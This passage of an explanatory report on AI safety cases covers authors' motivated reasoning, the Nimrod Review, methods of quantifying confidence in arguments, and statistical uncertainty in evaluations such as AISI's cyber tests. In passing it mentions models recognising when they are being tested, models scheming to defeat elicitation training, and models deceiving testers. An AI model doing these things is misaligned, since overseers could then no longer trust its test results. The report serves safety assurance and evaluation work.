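Interior and contextual doubts overlap, since both concern a mismatch between the argument and the world. Separating them is useful in practice because authors can often address an interior doubt by rewriting a step of the argument, while a contextual doubt requires someone to keep monitoring after release.

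Before accepting a residual doubt, a safety case's authors have to assess how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. Barrett and colleagues found no method for this in Assurance 2.0, and had difficulty doing it for their own example, a doubt about whether monitoring would detect a novel cyberattack within one day. To accept that doubt, experts would have to estimate the damage from an attack that went unnoticed for longer, but the safety case relies on monitoring because nobody can describe novel attacks in advance. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the system is resilient enough to cope with surprises, though they don't work out that argument. Until someone does, readers should be suspicious of a precise risk rating for this type of doubt.

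### Why authors argue towards safety

Authors are badly placed to find the defeaters in their own work. Barrett and colleagues call writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning. Psychologists distinguish reasoning to find out what is true from reasoning to reach a particular conclusion, and a team whose colleagues are waiting to release a model has an obvious conclusion in mind. Without being dishonest, the team could choose test tasks that are harder than a real attack, and so understate the risk.

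Barrett and colleagues propose to let safety case writers be biased and to have people with the opposite bias challenge them, as courts do with defence lawyers and prosecutors. The writers first imagine that their safety case has failed and ask why. Colleagues who didn't help write it then look for flaws, followed by outsiders. After each round, the writers revise the case or record what they can't fix as residual doubt.

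The evidence for this approach comes mostly from practitioners' reports. An outside review of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch, and someone involved credited this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. The comparison with a court also assumes that the prosecutor has enough time and access and that the judge is impartial. An outside tester who gets four days with a model is a weak prosecutor, and a company that rules on objections to its own argument is not an impartial judge.

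### The Nimrod Review

A British aircraft accident shows how badly this can fail. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its report, the Nimrod Review, in 2009.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence over the preceding years. Haddon-Cave found that fuel had most likely come into contact with a very hot air duct, and that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. This one was full of errors and missed it. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed.

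Some of the doubts were recorded. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and it did not make clear to the ministry how many there were. QinetiQ, the defence technology firm acting as independent adviser, supported the sign-off without properly checking the work.

Under Assurance 2.0, a single open item would have left the claim that the aircraft was safe unsupported. Here there were dozens, and the ministry still accepted the claim. A list of doubts offers no protection if the people who approve the conclusion don't have to go through it first, and appointing an independent reviewer is not enough if that reviewer doesn't read the material.

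### Greenblatt's objection

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that asking AI companies for safety cases would make their researchers think worse, because a safety case puts them "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He thinks the effect is stronger because a company very likely wouldn't stop if it failed to produce a good case, and would want the document to make the company look as good as possible.

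Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports with the strongest evidence on both sides. The reports would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. They wouldn't need to state how large the risk is. He admits that a company could pressure the writers to play down concerns in these reports too, but thinks it helps if their stated task is to find the best arguments for and against risk.

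Greenblatt also gives the main counter-argument, which concerns the burden of proof. Evidence about advanced AI will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for results that would embarrass them. A lack of evidence is a reason to pause if companies have to argue for safety, but a reason to carry on if critics have to demonstrate danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs with developers, but he expects that they would respond by writing bad safety cases, and that criticizing a safety case as poor wouldn't alarm anyone enough to bring about strong action. He would still accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, with criticism alongside it.

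Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. Engineers call this "paper safety", meaning a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues say that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, which is much of what Greenblatt is asking for. They think his complaint applies to how AI researchers have borrowed the method, and that it repeats a debate safety engineers have been having for years.

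They are right about the method, but Greenblatt's objection is mainly a prediction about what companies will do with it. Describing a good safety case doesn't show that a company in a hurry will write one. The Ministry of Defence had decades of good practice to draw on and still accepted the Nimrod's flawed safety case. AI companies have less experience and no established standards to meet.

A company that would distort a safety case could also distort the risk report that Greenblatt proposes instead. Haddon-Cave had earlier proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to keep attention on the dangers, but Feakins and colleagues say that industry authorities, including the ministry, reviewed risk cases and rejected them. Neither side cites an experiment on whether people find more problems when writing one type of document than the other, so the claim about how researchers think remains a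 plausible guess.

### Whether refuting a doubt raises confidence

Suppose a reviewer suspects a bug in the scoring software, and a check finds none. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether readers should then be more confident than they were before the reviewer raised the doubt, or just as confident.

When people identify a doubt about a claim and then eliminate it, eliminative argumentation implies that they should be more confident than before, because its count of eliminated doubts rises. In Assurance 2.0, the claim's logical status only returns to what it was before anyone raised the doubt, or "defeater". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes defeaters as adding an amount of doubt to a judgement, so removing that amount would also return confidence to where it started.

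Both answers can be right, depending on what the reader believed beforehand. Suppose the claim is 90% likely if the software works and 50% likely if it has a bug, and the chance of a bug is 10%. A reader who had allowed for this from the start would be 86% confident (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%), and a check that ruled out a bug would raise that to 90%. A reader who had never thought about bugs would start at 90%, drop to 86% on hearing the objection and return to 90% after the check. The second reader has also learned that they can overlook an obvious problem, which might be a reason to end up slightly below 90%.

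### How hard anyone looked

Seeing one doubt refuted gives readers little information about doubts that nobody raised. Bloomfield and colleagues leave methods of searching for defeaters to a separate document. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a "stopping condition", which lets the team writing the safety case stop once it is confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. But the team makes that judgement itself, and a team that has barely searched may feel as sure as one that has searched for months.

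Checklists help to some extent. Barrett and colleagues provide one for AI cyber cases, with questions about faulty logic, future uses of the model, missing risks and the authors' own biases. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) derives its categories from published safety cases, though its authors have not yet tested them with users. Lists based on past cases will catch familiar mistakes more reliably than problems peculiar to AI, such as a model recognising when it is being tested.

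Knowing who challenged the safety case, how much time and access they had, and whether any of their objections forced a change can help readers judge how serious the search for objections was. If a safety case lists 30 defeaters and the authors refuted every one, the system may be excellent, or the challengers may have raised only easy objections.

Readers could better judge how many doubts remain undiscovered if two teams searched separately. If each team finds ten doubts and eight of them are the same, there are probably few left to find, but if only one is the same, there are probably many more. Even this check can mislead when the teams have similar training, because they may find the same doubts and miss the same ones.

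## How evidence strength becomes confidence in the main claim

Even when every known objection to a safety case has been answered, a board still doesn't know how likely the main claim is to be true. To estimate that probability, someone has to judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports the claim above it, then combine those judgements up the tree to the main claim.

### What one failed test is worth

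In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether a model can break into company networks. Before testing, the developer's experts put the probability that it cannot at 0.7. The model then fails an intrusion test.

Suppose the claim is that a model lacks an ability, and the evidence is that it failed a test of that ability. A model without the ability would almost always fail, say with probability 0.98, allowing for an occasional lucky pass. A model with the ability might fail too, say with probability 0.30, because testers don't always bring out what a model can do. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.98 / 0.30, or about 3.3.

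Now imagine 1,000 such models. Of the 700 that lack the ability, 686 fail the test. Of the 300 that have it, 90 fail anyway. That makes 776 failures, and 686 of them come from models that lack the ability. In the notation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

(0.7 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.30) = 0.686 / 0.776 = 0.88

The failed test has raised the probability from 0.70 to 0.88.

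If the testers made only a weak attempt at elicitation, a capable model might fail with probability 0.60 instead of 0.30. Then 180 capable models fail, the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.6, and the probability rises only to 0.79. The score is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether to be 88% or 79% sure. To raise the experts' confidence to 95% with this one test, the testers would need elicitation good enough that a capable model failed only about 12% of the time.

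Passing the test would have been much stronger evidence than failing it, because there are few ways to pass without the ability but several ways to fail despite having it. With the original figures, 210 capable models and only 14 incapable ones pass, so the probability that a passing model lacks the ability is about 6%.

### How Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence

In Assurance 2.0, authors treat a leaf claim as true once its evidence is weighty enough. A high final probability isn't sufficient, because the experts may have already believed the claim before seeing the evidence. If they had started at 0.95, the failed test would have raised their probability only to 0.98, so it would have contributed very little.

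Confirmation measures are formulas for how much the evidence itself contributed to confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues describe two, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Ellery Eells. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use one named after the statistician I. J. Good. In the table, *C* is the claim, *E* is the evidence, P(*C* | *E*) is the probability of the claim given the evidence, and the logarithms are natural.

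| Measure | Formula | Good elicitation, starting at 0.7 | Weak elicitation, starting at 0.7 | Good elicitation, starting at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eells | P(*C* \| *E*) − P(*C*) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Keynes | log of P(*C* \| *E*) / P(*C*) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Good | log of P(*E* \| *C*) / P(*E* \| not *C*) | 1.18 | 0.49 | 1.18 |

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it describes the quality of the test and doesn't depend on what the experts believed beforehand. The other two measures describe how much the test changed the beliefs of a particular group of experts. Barrett and colleagues think experts should look at several measures to understand the evidence better. They also point out that Assurance 2.0 sets no minimum value for any of the measures and has no procedure for choosing the input probabilities.

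A second piece of evidence adds the most support for a claim when that evidence would be surprising if the claim were false. Running the same test again adds almost nothing, because a model that failed once will probably fail again whether or not it has the ability. If a different team designed a test with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first test's, another failure would raise the probability that the model lacks the ability from 0.88 to 0.96. Barrett and colleagues apply this idea to monitoring for new cyberattacks, which could draw on criminals' chat groups and companies' security centres. The two sources are more useful together if each picks up attacks that the other misses.

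### Two rules for carrying confidence upwards

Once each leaf claim has a probability, the next step is to work out the probability of the claims above. Suppose a claim *C* follows if its side-claim *W* and all its sub-claims, S₁ to Sₙ, are true. The probability that the argument for *C* holds is then the probability that they are all true together. If they are independent, meaning that the truth of one makes no difference to the chance of another, that probability is a simple product:

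P(*C*) = P(*W*) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

This is the product rule. The sum-of-doubts rule starts from the ways the argument can fail. It fails if at least one of the statements is false, and the chance that at least one of several things happens can't be greater than their separate chances added together. If the doubt about a statement is 1 minus the confidence in it, then:

P(*C*) ≥ 1 − (doubt about *W* + doubt about S₁ + … + doubt about Sₙ)

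For two statements that are each 90% likely, the product rule gives 81% and the sum-of-doubts rule gives at least 80%. The difference is the 1% chance that both are false, which the sum counts twice. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent. It is exact only when no two of the statements can be false together. The main advantage of the sum-of-doubts rule is that its lower bound holds however the statements depend on each other.

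Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on their argument that the company can detect a novel attack and shut the model down within seven days (C2.2.1). They invented the probabilities for illustration:

| Leaf claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2.2.1.1: detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| C2.2.1.2: safety case revised within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
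| C2.2.1.3: model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh value is 0.8, for side-claim W2.2.1 (there are no delays between the three activities). By the product rule, confidence in the seven-day claim is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17.

The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a lower bound of −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0. Based on the seven numbers alone, the chance that all seven statements are true could be anything from 0 to 0.6, the value of the weakest one, depending on how the statements are connected. A lower bound of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the company is certain to miss the deadline.

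### The 99.3% requirement

Barrett and colleagues then asked what probability each of the seven components would need for 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven have the same probability *p*, the product rule requires *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is 0.9927. The sum-of-doubts rule divides the 5% total doubt equally among the seven, about 0.7% each, so *p* is 0.9929. Under both rules, each component needs a probability of about 99.3%.

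Some leaf claims can reach 99.3% confidence. If a claim only restates a result, such as "the model did not score above the apprentice baseline", a checked record makes it practically certain. But one of the seven components is a forecast of whether executives would switch off a profitable product within a day, and it is hard to see what evidence could make anyone that sure of it.

The fragment is also a small part of a much larger tree. A case with 70 such components would need about 99.93% confidence in each to reach the same 95% overall, and 95% may be far too low for a catastrophic risk.

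### Why a more thorough case can score lower

Under both rules, adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the total, so an author who states an uncertain assumption gets a lower total than one who leaves it out.

Bloomfield and Rushby recalculated the seven-day fragment in 2025 and got 21.8% instead of 17%, because they multiplied confidence in the three leaf claims and left out the side-claim W2.2.1. They noted that confidence in any side-claim still has to be multiplied in afterwards. The higher figure doesn't mean the company is more likely to meet the deadline, though a reader who saw only the two percentages might think so.

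Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by raising the calculated value when an argument takes many small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are ad hoc and subjective, which makes assessments harder to compare. A company could also easily use these adjustments to improve its score.

A low product can also mislead because it measures the chance that every part of the argument holds. The claim can be true even if part of the argument fails. For example, fast detection can make up for a slow shutdown.

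The independence assumption is doubtful here too, since one team on one budget might be responsible for all three activities. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the product is exact in this case because the activities form a sequence. The second figure can be read as the chance of revising the safety case on time *given* that monitoring has detected the attack, and the third as the chance of shutting down on time given both earlier steps. Multiplying these conditional probabilities doesn't require independence. They are right about the arithmetic, provided that the numbers supplied are really estimates of the conditional probabilities.

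### Two lines of argument for the same claim

In the arguments discussed so far, the main claim depends on every statement being true. With alternative support, any one of several lines of argument would be enough to establish the claim, so adding more lines increases confidence in it.

Suppose a developer has two arguments that its model can't help a novice attack a power company. One rests on automated tests, and the other on a trial in which novices used the model. Each leaves 10% doubt. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

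But both might rely on the same assumption, for example that the practice network resembles a real one. Say there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, in which case both lines fail together. The doubt about each line is still 10% in total, so each must also have a chance of about 5.3% of failing when the assumption is true (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10). The chance that both fail is then:

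0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The remaining doubt is about 5.3%, more than five times the 1% it would be if the two lines of argument were independent. Nearly all of it comes from the shared assumption. A third line with the same weakness would reduce the doubt only to about 5.01%, and adding more like it could never bring it below 5%. The developer would do better to build a more realistic practice network.

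Bloomfield and Rushby show that combined confidence can vary widely when nobody knows how the doubts about each line of evidence overlap. Two lines of evidence that each give 49% confidence in a claim would together give 74% if the doubts were independent, but without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the independence of two pieces of evidence as a side-claim and multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in that side-claim. In their example, testing makes engineers 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code makes them 90% confident. If the two methods are independent, together they give 99.5% confidence. If the engineers are 90% confident that the methods are different enough, the result falls to 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim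 is weak.

However, 89.5% is lower than the 95% the engineers had from testing alone, and a second favourable analysis shouldn't make them less confident. The multiplication leaves out the 95% confidence that testing would still provide if independence failed. Including it gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

### One set of numbers, six answers

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use, because both take too little account of how an argument works. Their replacement has assessors choose a formula for each step according to how its sub-claims relate. They illustrate the choice with three sub-claims that have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

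| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, unknown dependence | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product of the confidences | 0.61 |
| All needed, each building on the last | Product of conditional confidences (0.9, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50%, 30%, 20%) | Weighted average | 0.87 |
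| Separate lines of support, complete overlap | The highest confidence | 0.90 |
| Separate lines of support, independent doubts | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The doubt about the claim ranges from 0.3% to 45%, depending on how the three confidences are related. A reader who isn't told the relation learns very little from the confidences, and the person who chooses it has more influence on the result than the people who estimated them.

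The weighted average can overstate confidence in a main claim that requires every sub-claim to be true. In another of their examples, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30% and everything else for 10%, and confidence in the three sub-claims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The average, 90.5%, is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the system would cope with the next hazard to arise. But the claim that it can cope with all of them can't be more likely than the weakest sub-claim, which is 80%. Most main claims in AI safety cases are of this second type. For example, "no unacceptable cyber risk" is false if the model is dangerous in even one way.

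### What Bayesian networks add

When sub-claims depend on each other in complicated ways, engineers can use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow represents a direct dependence. Each node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Software uses these tables to calculate the other probabilities.

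The two lines of argument and their shared assumption form a small Bayesian network, with one node for the practice network's realism and arrows from it to the two lines. Unlike the simpler rules, the Bayesian network can show how learning that one line has failed changes the doubt about the other. Suppose the trial with novices turns out to be misleading. If the two lines were independent, the doubt about the automated tests would stay at 10%. In the Bayesian network it rises to about 53%, because there is now a 50% chance that the practice network is unrealistic, which would make the tests misleading too.

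Networks require more estimates than the product and sum-of-doubts rules, and their results are harder to check. Barrett and colleagues count it as an advantage of the two rules that a manager can verify them by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of a network about testing conventional software. It includes a test oracle, which decides whether the software's output was correct. According to their inputs, faulty software passes the tests 5% of the time if the oracle is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. The overall chance that faulty software passes must therefore lie between 5% and 30%, but they report 33%, so there must be a mistake in either the inputs or the output. They do say that the inputs were "plucked from the air" and that relationships matter more than values, but the same mistake in a real safety case could go unnoticed.

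Software can't derive a useful network from the argument tree alone, because the tree doesn't show which sub-claims share a cause. Someone who understands the system has to add that information.

### What Dempster-Shafer theory adds

An ordinary probability of 0.6 that a model lacks an ability implies a probability of 0.4 that the model has it. An expert who gives the first number may not mean to imply the second. The expert may have mild evidence that the model lacks the ability and hardly any evidence that it has it, and otherwise not know.

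Dempster-Shafer theory lets an expert leave some belief uncommitted to represent what they don't know. An expert could assign 0.6 to the claim that a model lacks an ability and 0.1 to the claim that it has the ability, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in the first claim is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief in the opposite, is 0.9. The gap between belief and plausibility is the amount left uncommitted. A second expert who assigned 0.6 and 0.4 would have the same belief in the first claim but much more evidence against it, and readers couldn't see that difference if they were given only the 0.6.

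The difficulty is in combining several sources. The original method, Dempster's rule, discards the cases where the sources contradict each other and scales up what is left to total 100%. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that a fault lies in the filter, another is 99% sure that it lies in the shutdown procedure, and each gives the remaining 1% to the monitoring system. Monitoring is the only cause they both allow, so Dempster's rule gives it 100%, although both investigators thought it very unlikely.

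Researchers have proposed many other combination rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details remain unsettled. They think the theory may suit weighing evidence but fits poorly in the rest of a safety case, where the steps are logical. They prefer to find and address counter-evidence beforehand rather than carry a measure of disbelief up the argument tree.

### Graydon and Holloway's test

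Sound mathematics does not guarantee that any of these methods works. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages.

The evidence in favour was thin. Most proposals came with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. One team had 31 Master's students rate the strength of arguments. The method's answers differed from the students' by roughly one category on a verbal scale, about as much as a student's own ratings varied when repeated. But the team had used the students' ratings to set up the method as well as to test it. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its method would lead to more accurate assessments, though none of them had data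 on whether it did.

Graydon and Holloway then tried to reproduce each method's published example and get an implausible result by changing the inputs. They succeeded for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the others had no worked example they could reproduce, and they couldn't turn the third's example into a fair test, so these three methods neither passed nor failed.

Bloomfield and Rushby retell several of the counterexamples:

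- A claim has 20 sub-claims. Nineteen have strong support and one has almost none. Many of the methods still give the claim high confidence, because the 19 drown out the one.
- A claim has two sub-claims, with confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything.
- A system is safe if its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

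In the third example, the engineers are almost certain they have missed a hazard, yet the method's result barely changes. An AI developer with an incomplete list of threats would get the same false reassurance.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these problems because assessors calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound. By then, the assessors would have rejected any sub-claim with almost no support. The method also multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim about the hazard list, so 0.01% confidence in that list would reduce confidence in safety to almost nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that if a sub-claim were split into ten by dividing its test campaign, each part would deserve less confidence than the whole.

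The reply about the hazard list is convincing. The reply about the one weak sub-claim works only if that sub-claim is weak enough for somebody to reject it. Suppose assessors accept 19 sub-claims at 95% and one at 60%, which they judged just good enough. The average is about 93%, which again hides the weak sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their formulas are "not particularly sensitive" to one sub-claim among many, and suggest using the product and sum-of-doubts rules as a supplementary alarm. A simpler check is for readers to ask for the lowest confidence in the tree as well as the overall figure.

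Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that a method with known counterexamples might still do better on average than the alternatives, such as unaided judgement. They concluded that nobody should recommend these methods for deciding whether to put a critical system into service until controlled experiments or historical studies have validated them. Practitioners seem to share their scepticism. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one, who had used Bayesian networks, viewed them positively.

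### Where the probabilities at the bottom come from

All of these methods require probabilities for the leaf claims. For many claims about AI there are no statistics, so somebody has to forecast the probabilities. For example, nobody has a record of how often AI companies have followed their shutdown protocols under commercial pressure.

The Delphi method is one established way to do this. Experts give separate estimates, see a summary of what the others said, and revise their estimates over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they tried it with copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They created 50 simulated experts with 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The process ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave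 more weight to simulated experts whose estimates had stayed steady.

The procedure was used to estimate the chance that each of eight objections to the cyber safety case would turn out to be right. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. These included the objections that monitoring may not keep up with cyber risks (71%), that developers have reasons to avoid shutdowns (67%) and that attackers' own data could undermine the tests (73%). The eighth objection, that a model might scheme to defeat the extra training testers use to bring out its abilities, had an estimated chance of 19%. Over ten repetitions, each estimate varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

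Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had appeared after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known. The procedure gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated on this set. This is a good result because the human forecasts were made just before the questions closed and could draw on months of later news.

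Good calibration on one hundred questions doesn't show that the estimates for the safety case are right. One hundred questions is a small sample, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if 40% of the questions resolve as "yes", someone who answers "40%" to every question is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't show which events are more likely.

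The bigger problem is that most of the objections, unlike the Metaculus questions, don't have definite answers. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has no date or threshold, and "may" makes it hard to imagine what would count as false. Without a way to find out whether it came true, nobody can tell whether 71% was a good estimate.

The small variation between repetitions mostly shows that GPT-4o-mini is consistent, not that its estimates are accurate. All 50 "experts" were the same model with different instructions, so they shared its training data and its errors. The model's training data also ends in October 2023, so its 19% estimate for scheming could not reflect later evidence of models deceiving their testers.

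If the eight estimates were correct and independent, the chance that all eight objections were unfounded would be about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They expect further work by developers to fix most of the problems, call their confidence in the procedure preliminary, and think human experts should still take part for now.

### Numbers for comparison

Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Challenger space shuttle, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers had serious and justified worries about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but nobody had quantified those worries. Managers relied instead on precise numerical estimates that made a disaster look very unlikely.

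They still think numbers are useful, mainly for comparing arguments and finding their weak points. According to SRI's *Confidence Measures*, slides on Assurance 2.0 from Rushby's research institute, probabilistic doubt "is not used for overall decisions". It helps assessors keep track of the strong and weak parts of an argument and decide how much assurance work to do on less critical systems.

The seven-day fragment, for example, has two open objections. One is to the evidence that monitoring would detect an attack within a day, and the other is to the claim that the test of the shutdown protocol was realistic. Barrett and colleagues assume that refuting the monitoring objection would raise one input from 0.6 to 0.85, and confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to about 25%. Refuting the protocol objection would raise another input from 0.8 to 0.9, and confidence in the claim to only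 about 20%. They also judge that the monitoring objection would take less effort to settle, so the team should start there.

That advice is more reliable than the percentages behind it. If the experts had overestimated every input by the same proportion, the totals would all be wrong, but the work on monitoring would still bring the larger gain. The sum-of-doubts rule is too pessimistic to help choose between the improvements, because it gives 0 before and after either one.

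Comparing two different safety cases is riskier. One may score lower because it lists more of its assumptions or uses a different formula for the same kind of step. Comparisons are most trustworthy when the tree, the formulas and the people supplying the estimates stay the same and only one thing changes.

A decision to release a model may still depend on an absolute number. For a severe harm, the overall risk can come almost entirely from the chance that the safety argument is wrong, as in the earlier example of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The estimated risk can be five times higher if that chance is 5% rather than 1%, and no method described here can reliably distinguish between those two values for an AI system.

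If a safety case needs a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making it part of the claim, for example "95% confidence that reliability is better than *x*". Whoever writes the case then has to support that claim with evidence and a statistical theory suited to the system, instead of applying a general formula to a finished argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest rewriting the cyber case's main claim in this way, but leave the argument for the rewritten claim to future work.

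## How evaluation reports state measurement uncertainty

Statisticians have known since the 1920s and 1930s how to support a claim about test scores such as "95% confidence that reliability is better than *x*". They treat the runs or questions in a test as a sample and calculate how far the score could be from the one a much larger sample would give. This method covers only errors due to chance, which is often not the largest source of error in tests of recent AI models.

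### What a confidence interval covers

Suppose a model attempts a simulated network attack 10 times and succeeds three times. It scores 30%, but its success rate over thousands of attempts might be 20% or 50%. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. If the long-run rate were below that range, fewer than one in 40 sets of 10 attempts would produce three or more successes, and if it were above the range, three or fewer successes would be just as rare.

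The 95% means that if many teams each ran 10 attempts and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people often misread a confidence interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true value. A range with that meaning is called a credible interval. To calculate one, testers need a prior, meaning how likely they thought each rate was before the test. If they thought every rate equally likely, the 95% credible interval for three in 10 is about 11% to 61%.

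Neither interval gives the confidence in a safety case's main claim.

### When a model never succeeds

If a model fails a dangerous task in all 10 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. That is the highest rate at which 10 straight failures would still happen at least one time in 20, because the model would fail each run with probability 0.74, and 0.74^10 is about 0.05. After 300 straight failures, the same calculation gives about 1%. For larger tests, the upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of runs.

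In the earlier invented example, a developer's model solved none of 20 network-intrusion tasks. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 14% on tasks of that kind. To lower that upper bound to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 tasks without a success.

Even a 1% success rate can matter if attackers can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, they would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

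### Three out of 10 and six out of 10

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had completed it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of 10.

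One success shows that a model can complete the attack under AISI's conditions, but ranking the models is much harder. The interval for six successes out of 10 is 26% to 88%, which overlaps most of the interval for three out of 10, 7% to 65%. If nine successes fell at random across two groups of 10 runs, the groups would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time.

If we assume beforehand that all success rates are equally likely, there is still a 90% chance that the newer checkpoint's true rate is higher than the April version's. AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60% at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be expensive, because each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process.

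GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos each scored three out of 10, but their true rates could be 15% and 50%, so the equal scores don't show that the models are equally good, either.

AISI also reports how far each model got. Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps on average in April, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. These averages use more of the information in each run, but the steps depend on one another, so 10 runs of 32 steps provide much less evidence than 320 independent observations would. AISI's chart shades the area between each model's worst and best runs. Readers could mistake this range for a confidence interval, but adding runs usually narrows a confidence interval and can only widen the range or leave it unchanged.

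All these figures come from one simulated network. A thousand more runs on it would give a very precise success rate for "The Last Ones" but almost no information about other networks.

### Questions that come in groups

Most tests consist of many different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from an imaginary, infinite supply of similar questions. For right-or-wrong questions, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another, is:

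standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. A score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the interval is roughly 64% to 67%.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but they often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how similar the scores are within each group. On DROP, the correction roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. A cyber test whose tasks all come from a few hacking competitions could have the same problem.

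When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation cancels out. In an invented comparison, one model scores 65.5% on 5,000 maths questions and another scores 63.0%. Their separate intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the paired difference is 1.2 to 3.8 points. This excludes zero, so the first model is better on such questions.

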